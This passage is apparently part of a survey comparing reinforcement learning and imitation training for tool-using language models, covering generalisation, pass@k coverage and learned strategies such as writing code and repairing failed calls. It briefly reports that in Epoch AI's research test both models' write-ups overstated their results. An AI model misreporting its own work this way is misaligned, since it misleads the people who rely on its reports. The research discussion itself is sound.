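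Reinforcement learning improved every score, while more imitation training lowered them all. But reinforcement learning still depended on the first round of imitation. When Chu and colleagues left out that round, every run failed because the model produced rambling output in which the verifier couldn't find an answer to score. Reinforcement learning also did not restore the performance of a model that had already had too much imitation training.

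The reinforcement learning runs also had the advantage that the model could try again after a wrong answer, with the verifier's message in its context. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the changed card values by 6.0 points with up to ten tries, but by only 0.5 points with one try. Much of the benefit in the card game may therefore have come from practising with feedback.

The model whose score dropped from 80.8% to 1.3% seems to have kept giving compass directions whatever the instructions said. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) attributes this kind of failure to training examples that all have the same instructions, which the model can learn to ignore. When Lin varied the instructions and included worked reasoning in the examples, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, both with new instructions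 and on harder problems.

Researchers still disagree about how general the problem is. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has an advantage in models that handle images and text, and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for imitation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out important differences among the earlier experiments. Chu and colleagues used examples without long reasoning, and the models in another well-known comparison were trained only briefly. Many studies also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is different from whether it could apply new ones elsewhere.

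Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how the amount of data affects this comparison in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, including science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one correct solution per question, about 15,000 solutions, gave a smaller improvement. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per question, so they increased the imitation data to the same number of attempts, about 138,000. Imitation then did as well as reinforcement learning. About 98,000 of the attempts had wrong final answers, and including them helped, possibly because many of their intermediate steps were correct.

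Solutions from the model that had gone through reinforcement learning also worked better as examples than solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The best large dataset took 90% of its rollouts from the reinforcement learning model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and a model that imitated it generalised better than the reinforcement learning model itself. This fits the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that imitation does less damage when the examples are close to what the model already writes. The best imitation result therefore depended on an earlier reinforcement learning run. Hou and colleagues matched the number of rollouts used for training, but this leaves out the compute needed to produce the examples.

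Larger datasets may help because they contain more ways to solve a problem. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the method in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Models trained on more rollouts used the rare methods more often on new tasks and solved more questions with them. They also proved, for a very simple one-layer model, that imitation generalises to methods that are common enough in the data but not to very rare ones, while reinforcement learning teaches the model all of them equally. The proof assumes that training can calculate the average reward exactly. In practice, training samples only a few rollouts, which may not include the rare methods.

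Some of the apparent generalisation in these experiments is probably better formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2%, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, and the model trained to imitate 15,000 solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the imitation model's score suggests that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most of its responses. MMLU-Pro accounts for about 3 points of the 10-point average gain from reinforcement learning across the twelve tasks.

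None of these experiments on generalisation used scientific tools. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, where they gave Qwen2.5-7B a Python interpreter, trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems only, and tested it on three broader sets of questions. Before training, access to Python lowered the model's average score from 44.7 to 38.7. After training, it scored 53.2 with Python. Reinforcement learning had made the tool helpful even outside mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Its score fell from 51.8 to 46.6 with Python before training, then rose to 62.0 after training.

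The gain was smaller on GPQA, the most purely scientific of the three tests, which consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The smaller model's score rose from 32.4% without tools to 35.6% with them. Python can help with calculations such as solving equations, but not with questions that require knowing a particular fact, such as one about an enzyme.

The choice of tool could explain why this result differs from the one in SciAgentGym, where imitating the use of non-scientific tools made a model worse at science. A Python interpreter is useful in most sciences, unlike a calendar. Chen and colleagues did not train a model to imitate solutions to the same mathematics problems, which would have separated the effect of the tool from that of the training method.

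### The results side by side

| Study | Held fixed | What did better | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dariani and colleagues | Model, tools and test; similar training questions | Imitation over reinforcement learning | 5.5 to 8.5 points |
| Dariani and colleagues | Model, tools and test, but not the amount of training | Adding reinforcement learning to imitation, on two of three models | +3.0, +2.5 and −5.5 points |
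| Narayanan and colleagues, Aviary | Model, tools and test, but not the amount of training | Adding expert iteration to imitation | 14 points on cloning, little on literature |
| Narayanan and colleagues, ether0 | Test and approximate number of reactions, but not the model | ether0 over the retrained Molecular Transformer | 70% against less than 30% |
| Rahman and Rahman | Starting model, tools and test | Good and bad sequences over good ones only | 1.5 °C and 14 points |
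| Shen and colleagues | Model, test and imitation as the method | Examples with errors and corrections over examples without | 3.5 points |
| Chu and colleagues | Starting model and compute | Reinforcement learning over imitation under changed rules | 8.6 to 90.5 points |
| Lin | Type of task | Imitation with varied instructions and worked reasoning | Equal to or better than reinforcement learning |
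| Hou and colleagues | Model, questions and number of rollouts | Imitation with the best mixture of examples | Equal at first, then ahead with the 90/10 mixture |
| Chen and colleagues | Model family and test, with no imitation version | Reinforcement learning with Python over no training and no tools | 8.5 points for the smaller model |

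## Whether training adds new solutions or makes known ones more reliable

Most scores in these comparisons are based on one attempt per question. If reinforcement learning raises such a score from 30% to 60%, the model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may solve the same problems more consistently. The difference matters in science, where a laboratory might pay for hundreds of attempts at one hard problem. If training improves only consistency, anyone with a good verifier could get the same solutions by sampling the starting model more often.

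### Reading a pass@k curve

Researchers test this by comparing pass@k before and after training, with k as high as 256 or 1,024. If the trained model still solves more problems at large k, training has expanded the range of problems it can solve. If the starting model catches up, training mainly made the model more reliable.

To estimate pass@k for a problem, they run n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

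pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Suppose a test has 100 problems. Before training, the model solves 60 of them in 15% of its attempts, another 10 in 1% of its attempts, and the other 30 never. Training raises the success rate on the 60 to 70% but lowers it on the 10 to 0.1%. The expected scores are:

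| Attempts per problem | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 42.0 |
| 16 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| 256 | 69.2 | 62.3 |
| 4,096 | 70.0 | 69.8 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores more than four times as high as it did before training, but with 256 attempts it solves about seven fewer problems. It has learned to solve nothing new, so the whole gain at one attempt comes from more reliably solving problems it could already solve. Given 4,096 attempts, it still solves nearly all of the ten hard problems. A fall in pass@256 therefore means that some solutions have become too rare to find in 256 attempts, although the model can still produce them.

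Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. On a multiple-choice question, it would almost certainly succeed. A program that has to pass a set of tests is much harder to guess.

Comparing the starting model with the trained one is only meaningful for a number of attempts that someone could practically run. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so with unlimited attempts the starting model would eventually write any solution.

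### The sceptical result

The best-known evidence that training adds nothing new comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, all without tools. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

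They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as GRPO trained it on 2,000 competition problems. These are its percentages on the training problems and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
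| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the new problems, coverage fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Most of the drop came after step 150, when pass@1 on these problems had nearly stopped improving. Over the first 150 steps, reliability rose by 15 points and coverage fell by less than one point. When Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ended between 67.0 and 69.7. Some algorithms preserved the starting model's coverage, but none noticeably expanded it.

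Lucky guesses explain little of this. The team read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to its 25 hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its questions, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

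Imitation did better on this measure. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed above its starting model across the whole curve, because a stronger teacher can supply methods that the student would almost never try. R1 had gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation is better in general.

A later report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes a smaller version of the same tradeoff. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the models' output probabilities but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

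### Gains that a total can hide

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its total coverage falls, if it loses more problems than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it had solved no longer were. Training only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the starting model's, while training on problems with higher success rates could lower it. These results suggest that much of the lost coverage comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

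The lost problems matter out of proportion to their number. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra attempts help most on problems the model can solve but rarely does. A model that has lost those problems gains less from searching with a verifier, even if its average score is higher.

Longer training may also add new solutions. *ProRL*, a 2025 study from NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks. It reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model never solved, even with the largest number of attempts tested. But coverage fell steadily over 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' experiment, so training length can't be the whole explanation. The mixture of tasks and the safeguards against drifting too far from the starting model probably matter too.

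Some of the evidence for new abilities is weaker than it looks. *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent that did better in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen, and concluded that training had expanded what the model could solve. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the question, because training that only improves reliability can produce a similar pattern. In the invented example above, the trained model solves 59.6% of problems in four attempts, more than the starting model solves in sixteen, even though it has not learned to solve any new problems.

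Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used a much stricter comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which are networks of logical operations. After GRPO, the model could reach compressed solutions in 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. It had built shortcuts from simpler steps and could apply them to new variables and to a type of problem that training had never required.

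In a companion experiment with an artificial language of symbols, Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own successes. Performance improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Both methods explored, but imitation kept many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid steps that the model could reuse.

### How rare is too rare

These results conflict less if "new" is a matter of degree. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the sceptical result to the same limit as in the stoichiometry example, which is that training can't reinforce a success that never occurs. But whether a correct rollout appears depends on how many rollouts the compute budget allows.

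*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured whether training adds new solutions or makes known ones more reliable, using very small models in a puzzle game. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The best policy is to try the key a couple of times and then switch to the hammer. The researchers wrote all of the models' earlier training data, so they could control how often the models had seen anybody switch in time.

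When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it. Reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer, because the key kept earning rewards. The team then gave some runs four or eight times as much practice, and 15 of 20 learned to switch. The best predictor of whether a run would learn was the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout would switch and win. One run in ten learned the switch with about 10 such groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80.

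The same count roughly suggests that a large industrial run may learn methods that succeed too rarely for an academic experiment to learn. Xiaomi's run, described earlier, used 1,568 groups of 16 rollouts for each update. If a useful method appears and succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, about 2.5 groups per update will contain a success, and the run will reach the threshold of 35 such groups after 14 updates. A small run with 16 groups of eight would need more than 2,700 updates. However, nobody has shown that this threshold holds for models with a trillion parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that it shifts with the learning rate and the size of the model.

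### Whether a new combination counts as a new skill

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that transform strings of text. For example, one function might reverse a string and another might put an x after every letter. Applying both in turn changes "ab" to "ba" and then to "bxax". Before reinforcement learning, the model knew the individual functions but had not learned to combine them.

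A model learned to combine functions when it was rewarded for combinations of two, but not when it was rewarded for single functions. The skill extended to unfamiliar pairs and to longer chains than any in the training. It also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

Yuan and colleagues also object that others have used pass@k on tests that leave little room to show new abilities, because the starting model already solves most of the problems with enough attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the starting model scored 96.2% on MATH500 at 256 attempts, so coverage could have risen by at most 3.8 points.

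Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from another artificial task. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with eleven relabelled numbers. Some problems gave a number and a list of operations to apply to it, which suits working forwards through the list. Others gave the result and asked for the original number, which suits working backwards.

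Before reinforcement learning, one version of the model imitated only forward solutions, another only backward ones, and a third a mixture of both. All three solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%, and neither developed the other method. The mixed version learned which method to use for which problem and reached at least 95%.

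Krishnamurthy and colleagues regard longer chains of steps as an improvement in a method the model already has, whereas Yuan and colleagues call the ability to combine functions a new skill. The experiments are compatible. Both support the idea that reinforcement learning can build longer procedures from known parts, but neither shows that it can supply a missing part. Building longer procedures is already valuable for science, because many useful analyses are unfamiliar sequences of familiar operations. These results also suggest a clear role for imitation, which is to teach the model a wide range of methods before reinforcement learning begins.

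### What a tool makes reachable

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, start from an earlier theorem about models that only write text. Under this theorem, reinforcement learning reweights rollouts that the starting model could already produce, so a solution with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Tools change the argument because they supply some of the text in a rollout, so the model doesn't have to produce it. Lin and Xu prove that a tool enlarges the set of rollouts with a probability above some practical threshold.

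The proof uses an idealised tool that returns m random bits for each new input, and always the same bits for the same input. A model with the tool can get these bits with one call. A model without it has to guess them, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If p is the probability of a successful rollout with the tool, the same text without the tool has probability

p × 2⁻ᵐ

For m = 20, this is about a million times smaller than p, and with enough bits it falls below any threshold. A model with the tool can also ignore the tool, so it can still do everything it could do before.

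The PubChem identifier in the earlier chemistry question is much like these random bits. It has six digits, so a model that hasn't memorised it has about a 1 in 900,000 chance of guessing it at random. One database lookup returns it with certainty. Instrument measurements are similar.

A code interpreter is different, because its output follows from its input by rules that a model could apply in writing. Lin and Xu therefore add a limit on the number of tokens. Suppose a problem requires checking every whole number from 1 to 10 million separately. A program can do this with a loop of a few dozen tokens. If each written check took only ten tokens, a model working in text would need 100 million. The limit in their experiments was 16,384, enough for about 1,600 checks. A higher limit would allow more checks, but a larger problem could still exceed it, while the program would stay about the same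 length.

The theorem is about procedures, though, and a problem may have more than one. One of the paper's examples asks for how many pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 100 a certain polygon exists, where one number is its count of long sides and the other is its count of short sides. The trained model derives an equation, writes a program to test all 10,000 pairs and gets 940. Writing out 10,000 tests would exceed the limit. But the polygon exists exactly when one number is below 6 and the other is above 6, so there are 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs, and a model could reach this answer without the tool in a short piece of reasoning. The tool is much harder to replace when no shortcut exists, as in most simulations.

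Lin and Xu also tested the idea on 512 hard competition problems, comparing versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with and without a Python interpreter. The version with Python solved 51.3% of the problems in one attempt and 82.0% within 256 attempts, while the version without it solved 35.9% and 68.4%. The gap hardly narrowed with more attempts. Within 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems were solved only with Python and 1.8% only without it.

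This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tool. The version with Python had gone through reinforcement learning, and Lin and Xu identify the text version only as Qwen3-8B. The tool version also led by about 9 points at 256 attempts on the problems least suited to computation. That lead might mean that code helps with abstract problems too, but it could equally come from the training.

### Separating the tool from the training

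The ReTool project provides a better separation. Feng and colleagues tested four versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems:

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Warm start with code, no reinforcement learning | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Warm start and reinforcement learning, text only | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Warm start and reinforcement learning, with code | 67.0 | 49.3 |

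On the 2024 problems, adding code or reinforcement learning alone raised the score by 13 to 14 points, and adding both raised it by 40, more than the sum of the separate gains. This could be because the model had to practise with code before it could use it well. But on the 2025 problems, adding both raised the score by 37 points, less than the 47-point sum of the separate gains. The tool and the training clearly both help, but the results are too inconsistent to show that each makes the other more effective. They are also averages for single attempts, so they don't measure coverage.

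*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage directly, with the same search tool for every version of a model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions, either by imitation or with GRPO, then gave each version 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. One set of 100 test questions required two dependent searches, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up that director's nationality.

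The starting model solved 77 of these questions at least once. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. After imitation it solved 73, gaining three and losing seven, and its searches became much less varied. On questions with two independent searches, reinforcement learning reached 86 and imitation 85, up from 82 before training.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands an agent's abilities when one search depends on another, but too few questions changed to establish this. If training made no difference and each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. A question that the model answers correctly in 1% of its attempts has a roughly even chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so some questions will switch between solved and unsolved without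 any change in the model.

The difference between the two training methods is more convincing. The reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and missed one that the imitation model solved. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. But the imitation model was trained on only one expert solution per question, and Hou and colleagues had found that imitation improves greatly with more. The reinforcement learning model was also slightly worse than the starting model when given one attempt, 33.5% against 36.3%, so training did not improve both reliability and coverage.

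Zhai and colleagues themselves describe the mechanism as reweighting. Both the starting model and the trained one stopped benefiting after about two searches, and the trained model improved mainly at using the search results. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that new abilities in such cases should be credited to the whole system of rewards, search and outside information, not just to reinforcement learning. That seems right for scientific tools, because a database provides facts that reweighting can't, and the reward teaches the model when to look them up.

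### Periodic Labs' curves

Periodic Labs has published the only repeated-sampling curves from a very large training run on laboratory data. In its work on identifying crystal phases, the best of several answers from the model scored about 63% at the start of training, well above the average answer. Agarwal reports that the average then rose to about 63%. The best-of-several score also rose, which he takes as evidence that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

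The first part of the result is good evidence of greater reliability on real, noisy measurements. The second part is harder to interpret because Agarwal's talk and slides don't give the number of answers behind each best score. If that number was small, better reliability could have raised the curve without any new solutions, as in the invented example, where the score for 16 attempts rises even though the score for 256 falls. Extending the curves to several hundred answers per pattern would show whether the model had learned to identify phases that the starting model missed.

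### Evidence from research problems

Benchmarks can't show whether a model can discover something nobody knows, so the most direct test is to have it do research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

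There is strong evidence in the other direction from mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture is that any polynomial map whose derivatives meet a simple condition can be reversed by another polynomial map. A counterexample found with Fable shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Expert solutions could not have contained it, because no expert knew of a counterexample.

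Coverage matters most when searching for a counterexample, because one success is enough and a quick check can pick it out from any number of failures. In Epoch AI's test, each idea needed resource-intensive experiments, so it was important to choose well among a few attempts. Most laboratory science is closer to Epoch AI's test.

Neither result shows how much reinforcement learning contributed. The models had also learned from enormous amounts of text, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same model on either problem before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and number of attempts. The Jacobian counterexample proves that a trained model can go beyond its examples, but the evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model do so still comes from much smaller experiments, such as the one with Boolean circuits.

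## The problem-solving strategies that training produces

Success rates don't show how a model reaches its answers, so researchers read individual rollouts from before and after training, or count particular actions in thousands of them. Models often learn to write code for calculations, check their answers and retry failed tool calls. These habits are easier to observe than to explain, because they can come from the reward, a warm start or pre-training text.

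### Moving calculation into code

Feng and colleagues compare two ReTool rollouts on the same competition problem. In the problem, N is the greatest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. The task is to divide N by 1000 and add the quotient and remainder.

Before reinforcement learning, the model worked in text, rewrote its equations several times and settled on N = 5624, which gives 629. After reinforcement learning, it used one short script to find the remainders of 1000, 100, 10 and 1 when divided by 7, and another to try possible digits from 9 down. The second script returned 5694, which gives the correct answer of 699.

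In the first rollout, the model overlooked a number larger than 5624 with the required property, although Feng and colleagues use the rollout to illustrate how written calculation leads to numerical errors. The number 5624 does have the property, since 1624, 5124, 5614 and 5621 are all multiples of 7. But 5694 has it too, because a tens digit of 9 leaves the same remainder as a 2 when divided by 7. A loop that starts from the largest digits finds 5694 without that insight, so code replaced a search here as well as some arithmetic.

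Over 400 training steps, the share of ReTool's responses containing code rose to nearly 98% on two sets of AIME problems. The average amount of code grew almost fivefold, while responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. The model also began writing code earlier in its responses.

The model first learned to calculate with code by imitating the warm-start examples. Feng and colleagues made these by having a language model rewrite existing solutions, replacing hand calculations with code and its output. Reinforcement learning then led the model to write far more code, but the proportion that helped barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 86% of 471 pieces of code helpful before reinforcement learning and 89% of 5,010 afterwards.

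### Checking an answer

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to play it with a calculator. One puzzle asks for 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. In the printed rollout, the model's first attempt gives 55. Its second reaches 44 using 48 − 46 = 2, 99 − 11 = 88 and 88 / 2 = 44. The model then sends (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) to the calculator, gets 44 back and submits that expression.

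This model solved the puzzle in 4 of 16 attempts, while a version trained without the calculator failed in all 16. In the printed rollout, however, the model worked out the solution in text and then used the calculator only to check it. Evaluating the same expression again can catch an arithmetic error, but not a misread target.

Checking an answer by an independent method can catch more errors. In the earlier PubChem question, a mismatch between the database's weight and the sum of the atomic masses would show that the model had looked up the wrong compound. Whether a model learns to make such checks depends on the reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an extra tool call carries no penalty and sometimes corrects a mistake. The ChemToolBench score penalises unnecessary calls, so the model learns not to use tools for double-checking.

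The calculator check also began as imitation, because Xu and Wang had added a confirming calculator call to the warm-start examples whose answers were already correct. Reinforcement learning then raised the average number of calls per rollout from less than one to about one. On 1,024 new puzzles, it increased single-attempt accuracy from 35.8% to 56.6% with the calculator and from 26.4% to 50.6% without it. The calculator therefore added 9.4 points before reinforcement learning and 6.0 after the same number of training steps. Much of the improvement came from better play, which the model could also learn without a tool.

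### Repairing a failed call

Dariani and colleagues print a rollout in which a single wrong character could have made the whole answer wrong. The task is to find the structure of PubChem compound 258 in SMILES notation and use it to calculate logP, which describes how the compound divides between an oily solvent and water, and QED, which scores how much it resembles a drug.

In its first call, the model writes the argument's name as `compound CID`, with a space, and the server returns an unexpected-argument error. The model repeats the call with `compound_CID`, gets the SMILES string and passes it to the two property tools, which return −2.2187 and 0.1506.

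The ChemToolBench score rewards this repair. If the reference chain has three calls, the rollout earns 0.71 for making four calls and getting three right. Without the SMILES string, the model can't make either property call correctly, so ignoring the error would earn −1. Getting the name right the first time would earn 1. Training therefore favours avoiding the error most, then repairing it, and ignoring it least.

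Dariani and colleagues argue that imitation can't be the source of this behaviour, because the reference chains contain only successful calls. The model in this case had never imitated a reference chain, since it went straight to reinforcement learning. But that doesn't prove that reinforcement learning taught it to repair calls. It started as Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, whose earlier training probably included many programs, error messages and corrections. The rollout also comes from an unspecified point in training, and the model might have made the same repair before reinforcement learning.

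Examples without errors can still make a model better at fixing failed tool calls. A model that has imitated hundreds of correct calls has learned that the parameter is called `compound_CID`, and this could help it fix a mistyped name even if it has never seen an error message.

ReTool raises a similar question. In one rollout, the model runs a script that calls a function it hasn't defined, gets an error, writes "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and adds the definition. Feng and colleagues call this emergent because the warm start contained no explicit training in correcting code. But their instructions for creating the warm-start examples were to keep unsuccessful attempts from the original reasoning. The model had therefore seen solutions that recovered from a mistake, although perhaps not from a code error.

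The fair test of error recovery is to give different versions of a model the same failed calls and count how many each fixes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) did this with 191 unfinished rollouts from BFCL, a general benchmark for tool calls, of which the starting model had produced 100 and the trained model 91. The trained model corrected the error in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the starting model. The starting model therefore already had much of the ability, and reinforcement learning added to it.

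Settling the argument about imitation would require training two more versions of the model, one to imitate only successful tool calls and one to imitate examples with errors and corrections, like those in SciAgentGym. If the first matched the reinforcement learning model, knowing how to use the tools would be enough to explain the improvement. If only the second matched it, the model would need to see corrections but would not need to discover them itself.

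Earlier training can also make it harder for models to correct failed tool calls. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small instruction-trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Seeing a call fail raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54, measured over a fixed set of possible calls. Most of the increase occurred because the text of the failed call was in the context and the models tended to copy it. Reinforcement learning might, among other things, teach models to resist this copying, although Gumaan's models were much smaller than Qwen-2.5-7B.

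A count of repairs alone doesn't measure how well a model can repair its code. Feng and colleagues counted repairs by looking for words such as "oops" and "wait" between a failed piece of code and the next one. These repairs peaked early in training and then became less common. They attribute the decline to the model writing working code more often, which left fewer errors to correct. The method also misses any repair the model makes without comment.

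A model can correct a faulty tool call and still fail the task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 rollouts that contained errors. The model completed the task in 60.0% of the rollouts where it recovered from every error, 18.0% where it recovered from some and 20.6% where it recovered from none. Easier tasks may also have errors that are easier to fix, so recovery might not account for the whole difference.

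*SecondChance* (2026) distinguishes between correcting an error and recovering from it completely. The best model it tested, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases on its own and 27% with a repair plan. In one environment, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and a reward based only on task success would reinforce those runs too.

### Choosing when to call a tool

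Suppose a model uses a tool in a fraction q of its attempts at some type of problem. It succeeds with probability C when it uses the tool and D when it doesn't. Its overall success rate is

qC + (1 − q)D

As q rises, this changes at a rate of C − D. Training on success alone therefore encourages tool use if C is greater than D and discourages it if C is smaller. *PRIOR* (2026) points out that a model can become more accurate with a tool while using it less, because its accuracy without the tool may still be higher. This also helps explain why MENTOR's student models stopped using their tools when the reward depended only on the final answer.

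The formula includes no penalty for calling a tool. If C and D stay fixed, a tool that helps only slightly will eventually appear in almost every attempt. Two other studies show how far tool use can rise or fall. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on mathematics. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length without tools.

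| Study | Reward | Tool use during training |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Correct answer | Rose to nearly 98% of responses |
| Xu and Wang | Correct answer | Rose from less than one call per rollout to about one |
| *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* | Correct answer | Rose from 2.2 rounds of calls to 6.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | Correct answer, a bonus for each call and a penalty for excessive length | Fell from very few calls to almost none |

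Even by a generous estimate, correct answers needed fewer than 6.8 rounds. By contrast, Yu and colleagues' model was already good at mathematics without tools, so training gave it little incentive to start using them. The bonus for each call didn't help, probably because the model hardly ever made one. When Yu and colleagues first trained it to imitate rollouts with tools, it kept using tools during reinforcement learning, but it ended up only about as accurate as models without the habit of long reasoning.

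Yu and colleagues also found that their strongest models made fewer tool calls than the weaker ones, and that over 70% of those calls succeeded. They recommend thinking more before each call, which is plausible advice. But the comparison doesn't show that making fewer calls improves results, since a stronger model would write better calls anyway.

The evidence that models learn which tool to use is clearer. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model both a search engine and a code interpreter. After training, the model used only search on a set of factual questions, only code on mathematics, and both on more complex problems. It answered the factual questions about as accurately as another trained search model, with far fewer searches. ReTool's rate of 98% shows much less selectivity, although code may nearly always help on competition problems.

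### Fitting an experiment into an hour

In research, a model often can't run the full experiment and has to decide what to cut. Falck, Sabri and colleagues at the company Inherent trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model, to make these decisions (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026). Inherent announced the model in August 2026.

Faraday receives a research paper with one results figure removed. It has an hour and one-seventh of an Nvidia H200 processor to rerun the experiment, draw the figure and write an explanation. If the original experiment is too large, Faraday's instructions are to run the most faithful smaller version, such as one with a smaller model, fewer training steps or fewer repeats, and to cut no more than necessary.

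Faraday plans the work and interprets the results, and it calls Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a tool to do the programming. Codex used the small model GPT-5.4 mini for most of Faraday's training and the much larger GPT-5.5 for the final stages and the tests. Faraday trained on 242 tasks from machine learning papers and was tested on 68 from papers that apply AI to science, in fields such as chemistry, materials and weather forecasting.

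No program can decide whether a scaled-down experiment is a good replication, so the verifier is a language model with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. The judge, another copy of Codex, then has ten minutes to examine the original figure and the complete rollout, and it can rerun the code. The reward is the average of the judge's five scores, each between 0 and 1, for the figure's appearance, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, experimental effort and scientific integrity.

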